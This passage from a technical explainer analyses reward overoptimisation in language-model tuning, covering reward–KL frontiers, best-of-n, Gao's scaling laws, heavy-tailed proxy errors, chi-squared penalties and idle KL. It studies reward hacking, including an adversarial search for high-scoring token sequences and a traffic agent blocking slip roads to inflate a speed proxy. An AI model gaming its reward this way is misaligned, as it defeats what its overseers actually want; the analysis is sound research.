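The right-hand side averages to λKL(π_λ‖π₀) + λ ln Z over the tilted policy's responses and to −λKL(π₀‖π_λ) + λ ln Z over the reference policy's. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the identity. For responses A to D at λ = 1, the two divergences are 0.536 and 0.548 nats, which sum to the gain of 1.08.

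The paper states that this result "disproves the previously believed scaling of √KL". It doesn't. The identity has λ in it, and λ changes with the budget, so the identity doesn't say how reward grows with KL until λ has been eliminated. With Gaussian rewards, the tilted policy is a shifted copy of the reference distribution, and the two divergences are both equal to K. The price is λ = σ/√(2K). The identity then becomes

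g = (σ/√(2K)) · 2K = σ√(2K),

which is the root law. The paper also describes the earlier square-root bound as one that no policy can achieve, but in the Gaussian case the tilted policy achieves it at every budget.

The identity and the formula for the frontier are the same equation. Averaging log(π₀/π_λ) over π₀ gives KL(π₀‖π_λ) = ψ(1/λ), so the identity is g = (K + ψ(t))/t at the minimising t = 1/λ. The size of this reverse divergence relative to K depends on the tail of the reward distribution. For exponential rewards with K = 10 nats, the reverse divergence is only 1.7 nats and λ is 1.08, so the gain is 1.08 × (10 + 1.7) ≈ 12.6.

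The paper refutes the belief that the square root holds for all rewards, which Mroueh had not claimed. In the version that Mroueh and Nitsure presented at ICLR in 2026, the square root is still an upper bound that depends on sub-Gaussian tails.

The more useful contribution of Monteiro Paes and colleagues is a way to estimate the frontier before any training. They rewrite the gain as the covariance, under π₀, between a response's reward and the factor by which tilting multiplies its probability. A developer can therefore draw responses from π₀, score them, and reweight the sample to estimate both the gain and the KL for any λ. The estimates usually stabilised with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt, but needed more when λ was small, because a few high-scoring responses then receive most of the weight.

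The team estimated frontiers for a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model and a 7-billion-parameter chat model tuned for safety, using 10,000 responses per prompt. Best-of-n, with n up to 10,000, lay on or near the estimated frontier at every KL. Models trained with reinforcement learning were well below it.

The agreement is much better evidence at a few nats, where the weight is spread over many samples, than at the high end. An estimate that reweights 10,000 samples can't give a KL above ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. As λ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the best of the 10,000 samples, the one best-of-10,000 would choose. The estimated frontier and best-of-n therefore have to meet near that point, even if the true frontier is higher. With Gaussian rewards, the true frontier at 9.2 nats is 4.29σ, while the best of 10,000 draws averages 3.85σ.

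### Information and tails

A budget of K nats is enough to confine a policy to any set of responses that π₀ produces with probability e^(−K), whatever the reward. The best such set contains the highest-scoring responses, and how high they score depends on the tail of the reward distribution. At 10 nats, the set is the top 0.0045% of responses. It starts 3.9 standard deviations above the mean for Gaussian rewards and 9 above for exponential rewards. The frontier is higher, at 4.5 and 12.6 standard deviations, because the average of a set exceeds its minimum and tilting uses the budget more efficiently than a sharp cutoff. As K grows, the Gaussian threshold rises roughly as σ√(2K), the exponential threshold rises in proportion to K, and a bounded reward levels off at its maximum.

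Reward can therefore grow as the square root of KL for two reasons. Below about a tenth of a nat, it does so because KL is roughly quadratic near π₀, and this requires little more than well-behaved tails. Bai's runs reach tens of nats, where that argument no longer applies to whole responses. A square root on the frontier then requires rewards with a nearly Gaussian upper tail, which they may have because each reward adds up many small contributions.

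The tail in turn depends on the scale used to measure reward. Stretching the scale so that Gaussian scores become exponential does not change the ranking of responses, so best-of-100 picks the same responses with the same KL, but its gain rises from 2.51 to 4.19 standard deviations. Reward models trained on comparisons measure reward in log-odds, which have no maximum. If scores on this scale are Gaussian with a standard deviation of one point, 4.5 nats can raise the average by three points and 8 nats by four. A labeller would prefer a response at the new average to one at the old average 95% of the time after a three-point increase and 98% of the time after a four-point increase. Between 4.5 and 8 nats, then, the win rate barely improves, even though average reward keeps growing with the square root of the KL.

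## Why the true reward stops rising and falls

A larger KL budget permits every policy that a smaller one does, so the highest attainable reward can't fall as the budget grows. Similarly, extra rate never raises the minimum distortion on Shannon's curve. The gold reward falls in Gao's experiments because training optimises the policy for the proxy reward instead, which is like optimising a code for the wrong distortion measure.

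### Coding for the wrong measure

Dobrushin and Tsybakov introduced a version of this problem in which the encoder sees its source only through noise. According to *Nonasymptotic noisy lossy source coding* (2014), they solved it by replacing the true distortion with a surrogate, the average true distortion given what the encoder observed. For long sequences, the problem then becomes ordinary rate–distortion coding. *Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems* (2024) calls this remote source coding and credits Berger with a general technique for this replacement.

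Suppose a signal is normal with variance 1, and the encoder sees it with independent normal noise of variance 3. The best estimate of the signal is a quarter of the measurement. Coding that estimate gives a mean squared error of 0.75 + 0.25e^(−2R), which falls towards a floor of 0.75. But an encoder that treats the measurement as the signal, and reproduces it as accurately as it can, has an error of 3 − 2e^(−2R):

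| Rate (bits) | Error against the measurement | Error against the signal | Error against the signal, coding the best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.88 | 0.77 |

In the middle columns, each extra bit improves the proxy measure and worsens the true one.

The surrogate's counterpart in reward optimisation would be a reward model that gives each response its gold reward averaged over everything the feedback leaves uncertain. Any policy chosen from that feedback would then have equal expected proxy and gold rewards, averaged over the possible gold rewards. On average, raising the proxy reward would therefore raise the gold reward, and overoptimisation could not occur. Ordinary reward models are single best fits to the comparisons and don't have this property.

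Lapidoth studied encoders that use the wrong distortion measure, and *Mismatched Rate-Distortion Theory* (2022) extends that setting. A wrong model of the source does less harm than a wrong measure. According to *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* (2020), a Gaussian code applied to any real-valued source gives the same trade-off between rate and error as it does for a Gaussian source with the same second moment, so error still falls as rate rises.

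In most earlier work on mismatched measures, a decoder designed for the true measure can correct some of the resulting distortion. In the example above, it would divide the reconstruction by four. *Source Coding with Mismatched Distortion Measures* (Niesen, Shah and Wornell, 2008) studies the problem without such a decoder. Its motivating case is an image code designed for squared error but judged by people. This is closer to reward optimisation, where nothing corrects a response before a person reads it.

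Niesen and colleagues asked how large the true distortion can be for a code with a given rate and proxy distortion. When both measures are weighted squared errors and the rate is unlimited, the worst case is the proxy distortion multiplied by the largest ratio of true to proxy weight. If people's weight on one feature is nine times the proxy's, the true distortion can be nine times the proxy distortion. As the proxy's weight on that feature approaches zero, the worst case grows without limit.

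They also proved that, at a fixed proxy distortion, the worst true distortion rises with rate. Rate beyond what the proxy score requires leaves more ways for true distortion to increase. This result doesn't predict a fall in gold reward during tuning, though, because it concerns the worst code and holds the proxy distortion fixed, while tuning keeps improving the proxy score.

### Gaussian noise lowers the slope

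Let the gold and proxy rewards be jointly normal under π₀, with correlation ρ, and let the gold reward have standard deviation σ. Tilting by the proxy raises the average proxy reward by √(2K) of its own standard deviations. For each of those, the gold reward rises by ρσ on average, so the gold gain is

ρσ√(2K).

The gold reward still follows the root law, with a smaller slope. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise of equal variance, ρ is 0.71. At 8 nats the gold gain is then 2.8σ, whereas a policy tilted by the gold reward itself would gain 4σ. The proxy-tilted policy needs 1/ρ² times as much KL to reach the same gold gain, which is twice as much here.

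Tilting and best-of-n change a response's probability based only on its proxy score s. Responses with the same score therefore keep the same relative probabilities as under π₀, and their average gold reward, m(s), does not change. Stronger optimisation moves probability from lower scores to higher ones, so the gold reward can fall only if m(s) decreases somewhere. With jointly normal rewards it does not, because m(s) is a rising straight line.

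### A gold reward that falls

Now let the proxy score s be standard normal under π₀, and let the average gold reward at each score be

m(s) = as − b(s² − 1),

with a and b positive. Subtracting 1 from s² makes the average gold reward zero under π₀. The tilted policy shifts s upwards by t = √(2K) and leaves its variance at one, so s averages t and s² − 1 averages t². The gold reward is therefore at − bt². In terms of the root-KL distance d, where t = √2·d, this is

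√2·a·d − 2b·d².

This is Gao's best-of-n formula, with α = √2·a and β = 2b. For a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, the gold reward peaks at 1.6 when the KL reaches 8 nats:

| KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward if b = 0 | Gold reward if b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 18 | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 8 | 6.4 | 0 |

m(s) doesn't start to fall until s = 4, and π₀ exceeds that score about three times in 100,000 responses. The 200,000 responses in Gao's 100,000 comparisons would therefore include about six that score above 4. The proxy also predicts the gold reward very well under π₀. Their correlation would be 0.98 if nothing besides the score affected the gold reward.

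Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as a possible example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, even though extra words eventually stop helping.

The formula is exact for the tilted policy and approximate for best-of-n. With the same a and b, best-of-100 gets a gold reward of 1.46, while the formula gives 1.43 at the same KL. Best-of-1,000 gets 1.63, more than the tilted policy gets at any KL. Best-of-n does better because its scores are less spread out, and since m(s) curves downwards, spread lowers the average gold reward. A policy that is optimal for the proxy therefore need not be best for the gold reward, even among policies that use only the proxy's scores.

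A proxy's errors may also be confined to the responses it scores highest. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) represents the proxy's mistakes as a map from gold to proxy rewards. The map leaves the policy's KL unchanged, but mistakes among the highest-scoring responses make the win rate collapse as KL grows. For example, suppose a proxy ranks 99% of responses correctly relative to one another but places the worst 1% at the top. It orders about 98% of random pairs correctly, far better than any of the reward models described so far. Best-of-10 then beats a random response from π₀ 82% of the time, but best-of-100 does so only 37% of the time. With a perfect proxy, the figures would be 91% and 99%.

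### Correlation and curvature

The same approach works for other distributions when the optimisation is gentle enough. The covariance formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues also gives the gold gain of a policy tilted by a proxy. Rescale the proxy to have mean zero and variance one, and expand the covariance of the gold reward with the tilting factor in powers of t = 1/λ:

gold gain = c₁t + c₂t²/2 + c₃t³/6 + ….

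The coefficients are joint cumulants, which generalise covariance. The first, c₁, is the covariance of the gold and proxy rewards, which equals ρσ. The second, c₂, is the average of s² times the gold reward's deviation from its mean. It is negative when responses with extreme proxy scores, high or low, tend to have below-average gold rewards.

To express the gain in terms of KL, use the expansion K = t²/2 + κ₃t³/3 + …, where κ₃ is the skewness of the proxy. Eliminating t gives

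gold gain = c₁√(2K) + (c₂ − ⅔c₁κ₃)K + ….

Gao's best-of-n formula is therefore the first two terms of a general expansion, with

α = √2·ρσ and β = ⅔c₁κ₃ − c₂.

The coefficient α measures how well the proxy tracks the gold reward among ordinary responses. If the proxy's distribution is symmetric, β measures how far the relationship between proxy and gold reward bends down. This supports Gao's interpretation of the two coefficients, except that β in this expansion depends on the relationship under π₀ and not directly on unfamiliar responses.

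A positive β fitted at low KL does not prove that the gold reward will decline, because negative skewness alone can make β positive. Suppose the gold reward equals the proxy, and the proxy has a skewness of −1, meaning a longer lower tail. The two-term formula then has α = 1.41 and β = 0.33, so it predicts a peak at 4.5 nats. But the gold reward never falls, because it is the quantity being maximised.

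At small budgets the first term dominates, since √K is much larger than K. Any proxy that correlates positively with the true reward therefore helps at first. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a related result called Goldilocks' law. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy improves on the starting level even when it contains little information about the true reward. In the same model, an agent without that limit causes a catastrophe.

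### Where the expansion stops working

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to t = 4.5 when the proxy is normal. The third term of the expansion, c₃t³/6, is then about 15c₃, so even c₃ = 0.1 would change the gold reward by 1.5, almost as much as the gain at the peak in the example.

A small change to m(s) can remove the fall. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1 as before, adding 0.01(s³ − 3s) to m(s) changes the gold reward by at most 0.02 for the 95% of responses with scores between −2 and 2. Under the tilted policy, it adds 0.01t³, and the gold reward no longer falls. Subtracting the same term instead moves the peak from 8 nats to 4 and lowers it from 1.6 to 1.24. The three cases would be hard to tell apart using data from π₀. Gao's two-term formula predicted gold rewards out to 10 nats, but this depended on the reward models involved, and the expansion gives no reason to expect it in general.

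This expansion contains only powers of d, so its slope at the origin is finite. It doesn't produce the formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β ln d), whose slope there is infinite. Gao's team chose the logarithm by trial and error, and Rafailov and colleagues also used it without deriving it. Aouad and colleagues still treat the rise and fall as an empirical finding.

Assuming that m(s) grows like s(α − β ln s) would give a similar curve at large d, but it would assume the shape that needs explaining. The derivation would also require reinforcement learning to follow the tilted policy, which it does not do closely. The logarithmic formula appears to have no published derivation.

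### When the proxy has a heavy tail

All these calculations assume that the tilted policy exists. It doesn't if the proxy's upper tail is heavier than exponential. In that case, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from π₀ can achieve unlimited proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the gold reward can then be no higher than it was under π₀.

The construction gives extreme scores a tiny probability. Suppose the chance that a response from π₀ scores above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. Raising the share of responses above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred increases the average proxy reward by 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the share above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of one, its average can rise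 by at most 0.55 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

Kwa and colleagues show that a language model can implement such a policy, because the reward depends only on the finished text. But the theorem shows only that these policies exist, and they note that the outcome of a real run depends on the training dynamics.

They also prove that when the error is light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no maximum, lowering the KL penalty weight λ raises the gold reward without limit. The term exp((gold + error)/λ) factors into exp(gold/λ) and exp(error/λ), so with independent error, tilting by the proxy tilts the gold reward and the error separately. The tilted policy's gold reward therefore never falls as λ decreases.

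"Light-tailed" must exclude exponential tails here, although the paper's definition includes them. Suppose the gold reward is normal and the error is exponential, each with a standard deviation of 1. Then no tilted policy exists once λ reaches 1, and the gold gain approaches a ceiling of 1 as the KL divergence grows. At 7.1 nats the gain is 0.9, compared with 2.7 for normal error with the same variance.

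Under best-of-n, even an independent error can make the gold reward fall. Suppose one response in a thousand triggers a glitch that adds 100 points to its proxy score, whatever its quality, and the proxy is otherwise perfect. Best-of-n then picks the best glitched response, or the best response overall if none is glitched. If gold rewards are standard normal, the average gold reward is 2.3 for n = 100, 1.4 for n = 1,000, 1.5 for n = 10,000 and 2.5 for n = 100,000. The tilted policy's gold reward never falls, but most of its early KL comes from shifting probability to glitched responses, so its gold reward has risen by only 0.1 when the KL reaches 6.4 nats.

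This example also conflicts with a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025). Under the theorem, which covers best-of-n and similar methods, any bounded gold reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. In the glitch example the gold reward rises, falls and rises again, even if we cut off extreme gold rewards to make them bounded. The theorem needs the further condition that m(s) itself turns at most once. The quadratic example satisfies this condition and, with different signs for a and b, produces all four patterns the paper lists: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline.

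### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, the 7-billion-parameter Starling and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous.

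Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the team also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. The best sequence scored only a few points above average, and the Llama model gave it a probability of around e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

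These tests suggest that catastrophic exploitation at tiny KL is unlikely for these two models. They are weaker evidence about larger KL budgets, because 16,000 samples give little information about responses rarer than one in 16,000, and a policy with a budget of about 10 nats can concentrate on those responses. The search also covered only a small part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed reward is evidence, but not proof, that the error is light-tailed.

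If errors are light-tailed, the fall Gao measured needs another explanation. The team favours the explanation that the error depends on the gold reward. Optimising for high error may favour features that people dislike. This fits the quadratic example, in which the proxy's overestimate grows as its score rises. The team acknowledges that Gao's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

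The problem can occur even when the error averages zero at every level of gold reward. In the paper's example, the gold reward is standard normal. Responses with gold rewards between −1 and 1 receive normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others receive none. The highest proxy scores then go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large positive errors. As the acceptance threshold rises, the average gold reward tends to 1, the top of the noisy range, instead of growing without limit. (The paper incorrectly gives the limit as 0.) *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses the problem formally without assuming that the goal and the error are independent.

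Capping the proxy reward would remove its heavy tail, but this is a drawback when the large rewards are real. Kwa's team gives the example of an agent that trades shares. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

### Bounds that connect proxy and gold

Several theorems limit the gold reward without assuming a particular distribution. Mroueh derives a bound that closely resembles Gao's best-of-n formula. If the proxy is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ and overestimates the gold reward by enough, the gold gain is at most

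σ√(2·KL(proxy-tuned policy‖π₀)) − δ·KL(gold-tuned policy‖π₀),

where δ measures the overestimation and both policies use the same λ. Mroueh presents this as an explanation for the fall.

The two KL terms belong to different policies, so the bound isn't a function of a single KL. Overestimation in this sense also doesn't imply that the true reward falls. With a normal gold reward and independent normal noise, both of variance one, the condition holds at every λ, but δ shrinks in proportion to λ. The bound is then 1.5/λ and the true gain is 1/λ, so both keep rising as λ falls. The bound forces a decline only if δ stays large as optimisation gets stronger, which is close to assuming that the proxy gets worse at high scores.

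For best-of-n, Mroueh considers a proxy whose error never exceeds ε. This error can change the gold gain by at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the policy and π₀, and that distance is at most one. A proxy that is always within half a point of the gold reward can therefore reduce the gold gain by at most one point, however large n is. In Gao's runs, the gold reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising, so the gap between them kept widening, and any such ε would have to be large.

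Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare the gold rewards of two policies with the same λ, one tilted by the proxy and one by the gold reward. Their formula contains the proxy's error as exp(error/λ), so an overestimate of one point multiplies a response's weight by 2.7 at λ = 1 and by 22,000 at λ = 0.1. They conclude that the loss of gold reward grows as the error grows and as λ falls, and that this explains overoptimisation.

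The formula supports a narrower conclusion. When the error is independent of the gold reward, the two policies reach the same gold reward at every λ, however large the error, but the proxy-tuned policy uses more KL to get there. It uses twice as much if the error and the gold reward are both normal with equal variance. As in the quadratic example, the decisive factor is how the error varies with the gold reward.

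The same team proves that averaging n independently trained reward models shrinks the gap in proportion to 1/√n, if the rewards are bounded and the models are correct on average. Averaging therefore reduces errors that differ between training runs, but not errors that every model shares, such as a preference for long answers learned from the same data. The team leaves these systematic biases to future work.

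### A stricter penalty

KL is lenient towards rare responses that become much more common, because it counts only the logarithm of the increase. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead:

χ²(π‖π₀) = average over π of [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) − 1].

In the first heavy-tail example, the policy moved one response in a hundred to scores above 1,000, where π₀ put only one in a billion. The KL divergence was only 0.15 nats, but the χ² divergence was about 100,000. No policy can raise the expected reward by more than √χ² times the reward's standard deviation under π₀. So if the proxy's variance is finite, a tiny χ² divergence can't produce unlimited gains, even if the proxy has a heavy tail.

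Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward under the reference policy. They then prove a lower bound on the true gain. With each gain measured in standard deviations of its own reward,

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)]/ρ.

The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. A policy can raise the remainder by at most √χ² times its standard deviation, so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward. The bound uses only the correlation and requires no assumptions about tails, independence or curvature.

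That generality makes the guarantee weak at the KL levels of real training runs. For normal rewards and a correlation of 0.8, the bound for the tilted policy becomes negative at about 0.9 nats, even though the true reward is still rising. For best-of-n, the bound becomes negative soon after n = 20, or about 2 nats.

χ² should also help at small budgets for another reason. The policy that maximises reward under a χ² penalty multiplies each response's probability by a factor linear in the proxy score, as long as no factor would be negative. Its true gain then depends only on the covariance c₁, so the gold reward rises in proportion to √χ² whatever the shape of m(s). At larger budgets, the formula would give low-scoring responses negative probabilities, so the policy gives them zero probability and concentrates on high-scoring ones. The curvature of m(s) then matters again, and the gold reward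 can fall.

Laidlaw's team tested the penalties in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. Without regularisation, the controlled cars blocked the slip roads, which kept motorway traffic fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely.

For language models, the team used a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy, with five random seeds per setting:

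| Penalty | Median true reward | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no tuning | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| None | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| χ² | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Without a penalty, the true reward dropped far below its starting level. Proxy error that is independent of quality can't cause this drop in a policy that only reweights responses by proxy score, because when two responses have the same error, the better one scores higher. The drop suggests that the error depends on quality, or that reinforcement learning changed the policy in ways other than reweighting by proxy score.

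The advantage of χ² over KL is less certain. It is 0.13 points, about half the spread between seeds under the KL penalty. Both results also use the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, which a developer normally can't measure. The smaller variation between seeds under χ² is better evidence for it. The team also found that χ² worked across a wider range of coefficients.

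## KL that buys no reward

Reinforcement learning can change the wording, tone or layout of a response in ways that barely affect the proxy reward. These changes still increase the policy's KL divergence from π₀, so two methods can have the same KL and very different rewards.

### Useful and idle KL

Take a single prompt, and let s be the proxy score of a response. Drawing a response from a policy amounts to drawing a score and then drawing one of the responses with that score. Let P(s) and P₀(s) be the distributions of scores under π and π₀, and let π(y|s) be the probability of y among responses that score s. Then

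ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] = ln[P(s)/P₀(s)] + ln[π(y|s)/π₀(y|s)],

and averaging over responses from π gives

KL(π‖π₀) = KL(P‖P₀) + average over s of KL(π(y|s)‖π₀(y|s)).

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. Expected proxy reward depends only on P, so the first term is useful KL and the second is idle KL. Idle KL resembles the prior mismatch that raises a VAE's rate without adding information.

The tilted policy and best-of-n with random tie-breaking have no idle KL, because neither changes the relative probabilities of responses with the same score. In the earlier right-or-wrong example, where π₀ is correct 10% of the time, best-of-10 succeeds 65% of the time with a KL of 0.89 nats. If it instead breaks ties by keeping the shortest response, and no two responses have the same length, it succeeds just as often but its KL rises to 1.40 nats.

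Training can also add KL without reward by changing style. In the example with responses A to D, the tilted policy with λ = 1 earns a reward of 2.08 at 0.536 nats. Suppose π₀ opens 10% of its responses with "Sure!", whichever response follows, and tuning raises this to 90%. If the reward ignores the opening, the change adds 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 1.758 nats and no reward. The total of 2.294 nats is almost enough to give response D every time and earn 3.00.

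Small changes also accumulate over a long response. Moving from an even choice between two synonyms to a 60:40 preference adds 0.02 nats of KL, so 200 such choices add 4 nats. With Gaussian rewards, the same 4 nats could have raised the average reward by 2.8 standard deviations.

A policy can waste useful KL too, by giving its scores a badly shaped distribution. To measure all the waste at once, compare π with the tilted policy π_λ that has the same expected proxy reward. The identity behind the frontier formula then gives

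KL(π‖π₀) = KL(π_λ‖π₀) + KL(π‖π_λ).

The first term on the right is the least KL that can achieve this reward, and the second is the excess. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* uses an equivalent expression for the gap between best-of-n and the tilted policy. Since π_λ has no idle KL, applying the chain rule to the excess separates the cost of the score distribution's shape from idle KL:

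| Policy | Least KL for its reward | Cost of shape | Idle KL | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted, λ = 1, with the new opening | 0.536 | 0 | 1.758 | 2.294 |
| Best-of-10, right or wrong, shortest wins ties | 0.890 | 0 | 0.513 | 1.403 |
| Best-of-100, Gaussian rewards | 3.144 | 0.471 | 0 | 3.615 |

The extra KL due to the shape of a policy's distribution depends on the reward scale. If the reward is a response's rank under π₀, expected reward equals the win rate against π₀, and best-of-n uses at most about 0.02 nats more KL than the minimum needed for the same win rate. Khalaf and colleagues prove that drawing n at random from a Poisson distribution lowers this excess to at most 0.007 nats.

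Beirami and colleagues describe a cruder method, rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses until one reaches a threshold score. It also adds no KL beyond what its change in the reward distribution requires. But at 1.40 nats it wins 88% of comparisons, while best-of-10 wins 91% at the same KL.

A real reward model rarely gives two different responses exactly the same score, so almost no KL is strictly idle. A useful split between shape and idle KL requires grouping nearby scores into bins, which makes the split partly a matter of choice, since wider bins count more KL as idle. The total excess doesn't depend on the bins.

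### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They suggest this is because best-of-n searches close to π₀, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n, while each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Without a penalty, the KL of reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

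For small changes, KL behaves like a squared distance, so it would grow in proportion to the number of steps if the steps went in random directions, and with the square of that number if they all went in the same direction. The measured growth rate therefore suggests that most of the KL came from steady drift rather than random jitter. Steady drift can still add KL without raising reward, for instance if every update makes the tone slightly more formal.

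Removing idle KL would explain why the runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy reward at a given KL, but not why their gold reward was unchanged. If training changed only how often each proxy score occurred, gold reward would depend only on the distribution of scores, and runs with similar distributions would have similar gold rewards, with or without a penalty. But the penalised runs had higher proxy scores at the same gold reward.

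One possible explanation is that KL that doesn't affect the proxy reward may still raise or lower the gold reward, so a penalty that removes this KL removes both effects. Differences in the spread of scores could also contribute. PPO's built-in limit on how far each update moves the policy also slows the growth of KL, and it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, though Gao's team doesn't know why.

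### How far training falls short of the frontier

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the gap between trained models and the frontier. For summarisation, they started from Pythia-1B fine-tuned on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries, and scored its outputs with a reward model of the same size. For safety, they used Zephyr-7B with prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to elicit harmful responses, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

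The team estimated the frontier by reweighting 10,000 responses per prompt, with λ between 0.01 and 10. They trained models with PPO and with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response with others to the same prompt. They did 56 training runs, 13 with each algorithm for safety and 15 with each for summarisation, varying the KL coefficient, learning rate, batch size and other settings.

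The highest reward gains within the KL range of each estimated frontier were:

| | BeaverTails safety | TL;DR summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| KL range (nats) | 0 to 9.14 | 0 to 7.96 |
| Estimated frontier | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| Best GRPO run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| Best PPO run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

The best GRPO runs reached 77% and 73% of the frontier's highest gain, and the best PPO runs reached 75% and 55%. (The team left the two best PPO summarisation runs out of its main plot because they were noisy. The run it plotted reached 0.187.) These percentages understate the wasted KL. Where the frontier follows the root law, a policy with three quarters of the available reward could have reached the same reward with 56% of its KL.

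Poor settings probably explain some of PPO's shortfall, since its highest gains on the safety task ranged from 0.92 to 2.08 across the sweep. They are less likely to explain GRPO's, since its 13 safety runs all peaked between 1.89 and 2.12. Best-of-n's near-perfect score partly reflects the limit on sample size described earlier, but best-of-n also stayed close to the frontier at lower KL, where both training methods were well below it.

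Two methods can reach the same KL with different resources. Best-of-n can score thousands of responses to each prompt before choosing one, whereas a trained model has to produce a good response in a single attempt, using the same weights for every prompt.

The paper attributes the shortfall to a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning, but doesn't separate idle KL from a badly shaped score distribution. Its estimator could measure a trained model's total excess KL. One would find the λ at which the estimated frontier has the same reward as the model, then subtract the frontier's KL from the model's. Comparing binned scores from the model and from π₀ would then show how much of the excess is idle.

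### Why a penalty may not remove idle KL

A policy that exactly maximises reward minus λ times KL has no KL that could be removed without losing reward, because removing it would lower the penalty. In practice, a penalty does seem to reduce this unnecessary KL. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 mathematics problems, with a reward for matching the correct answer. With a stronger penalty, the model reached the same reward at a lower KL.

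They also found that several widely used programs don't apply the intended KL penalty. KL is an average over the policy's own responses, so changing the policy changes both the log ratio of each response and how often each response occurs. Differentiating a sampled estimate of KL captures only the first effect. When the estimate is the plain log ratio, that part of the gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without holding the policy near π₀. In the Llama experiment, this version used the most KL for its reward at every coefficient.

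GRPO's estimate adds π₀/π − 1 to the log ratio, and differentiating the result gives, on average, the gradient of KL(π₀‖π) instead of KL(π‖π₀). *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares how strongly the two gradients pull the policy back towards π₀. The correct gradient weights each sample by ln(π/π₀), whereas GRPO weights it by 1 − π₀/π. These weights are 0.049 and 0.048 for a token that has become 5% more likely, but 4.6 and 0.99 for one that has become 100 times more likely.

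The error should therefore matter little while the policy is near π₀. Tang and Munos found that the correct and GRPO-style penalties gave similar reward–KL curves with a coefficient of 0.001. The penalties behaved differently when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a much larger KL. In that experiment, the GRPO-style penalty did little to reduce the KL.

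A faulty KL penalty is unlikely to be the main reason that trained models fell short in the experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues. PPO normally subtracts the log ratio from the reward. Liu's team proves that this gives the correct gradient, yet PPO did no better than GRPO.

Noise in the gradient is another possible cause of excess KL. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews using two versions of the penalty gradient, both correct on average but one less noisy. They trained 18 models with each version, with penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1, then selected the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. The less noisy version produced 76% of these, and 95% of those with KL below 5 nats. At least some of the excess KL in reinforcement learning is therefore avoidable.

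Idle KL can also lower the optimal reward under a KL penalty. For right-or-wrong rewards, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits KL into one term for the change in success rate and two terms for the KL within correct and within incorrect answers, with the last two weighted by how often such answers occur. If training can't remove D nats of idle KL from correct answers, and incorrect answers have none, each correct answer incurs an extra penalty of λD, and the optimal log-odds of success fall by D. If π₀ is correct 10% of the time and λ = 0.25, the optimal success rate is 86% without idle KL and 45% with two nats of it among correct answers.

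### Dividing KL among prompts

A policy can also use KL on some prompts when the same KL would raise reward more on others. Dividing a KL budget among prompts is like dividing a code's rate among independent sources, where the best division gives every source that receives any rate the same marginal benefit per nat. Using the same λ for every prompt divides the KL budget in this way.

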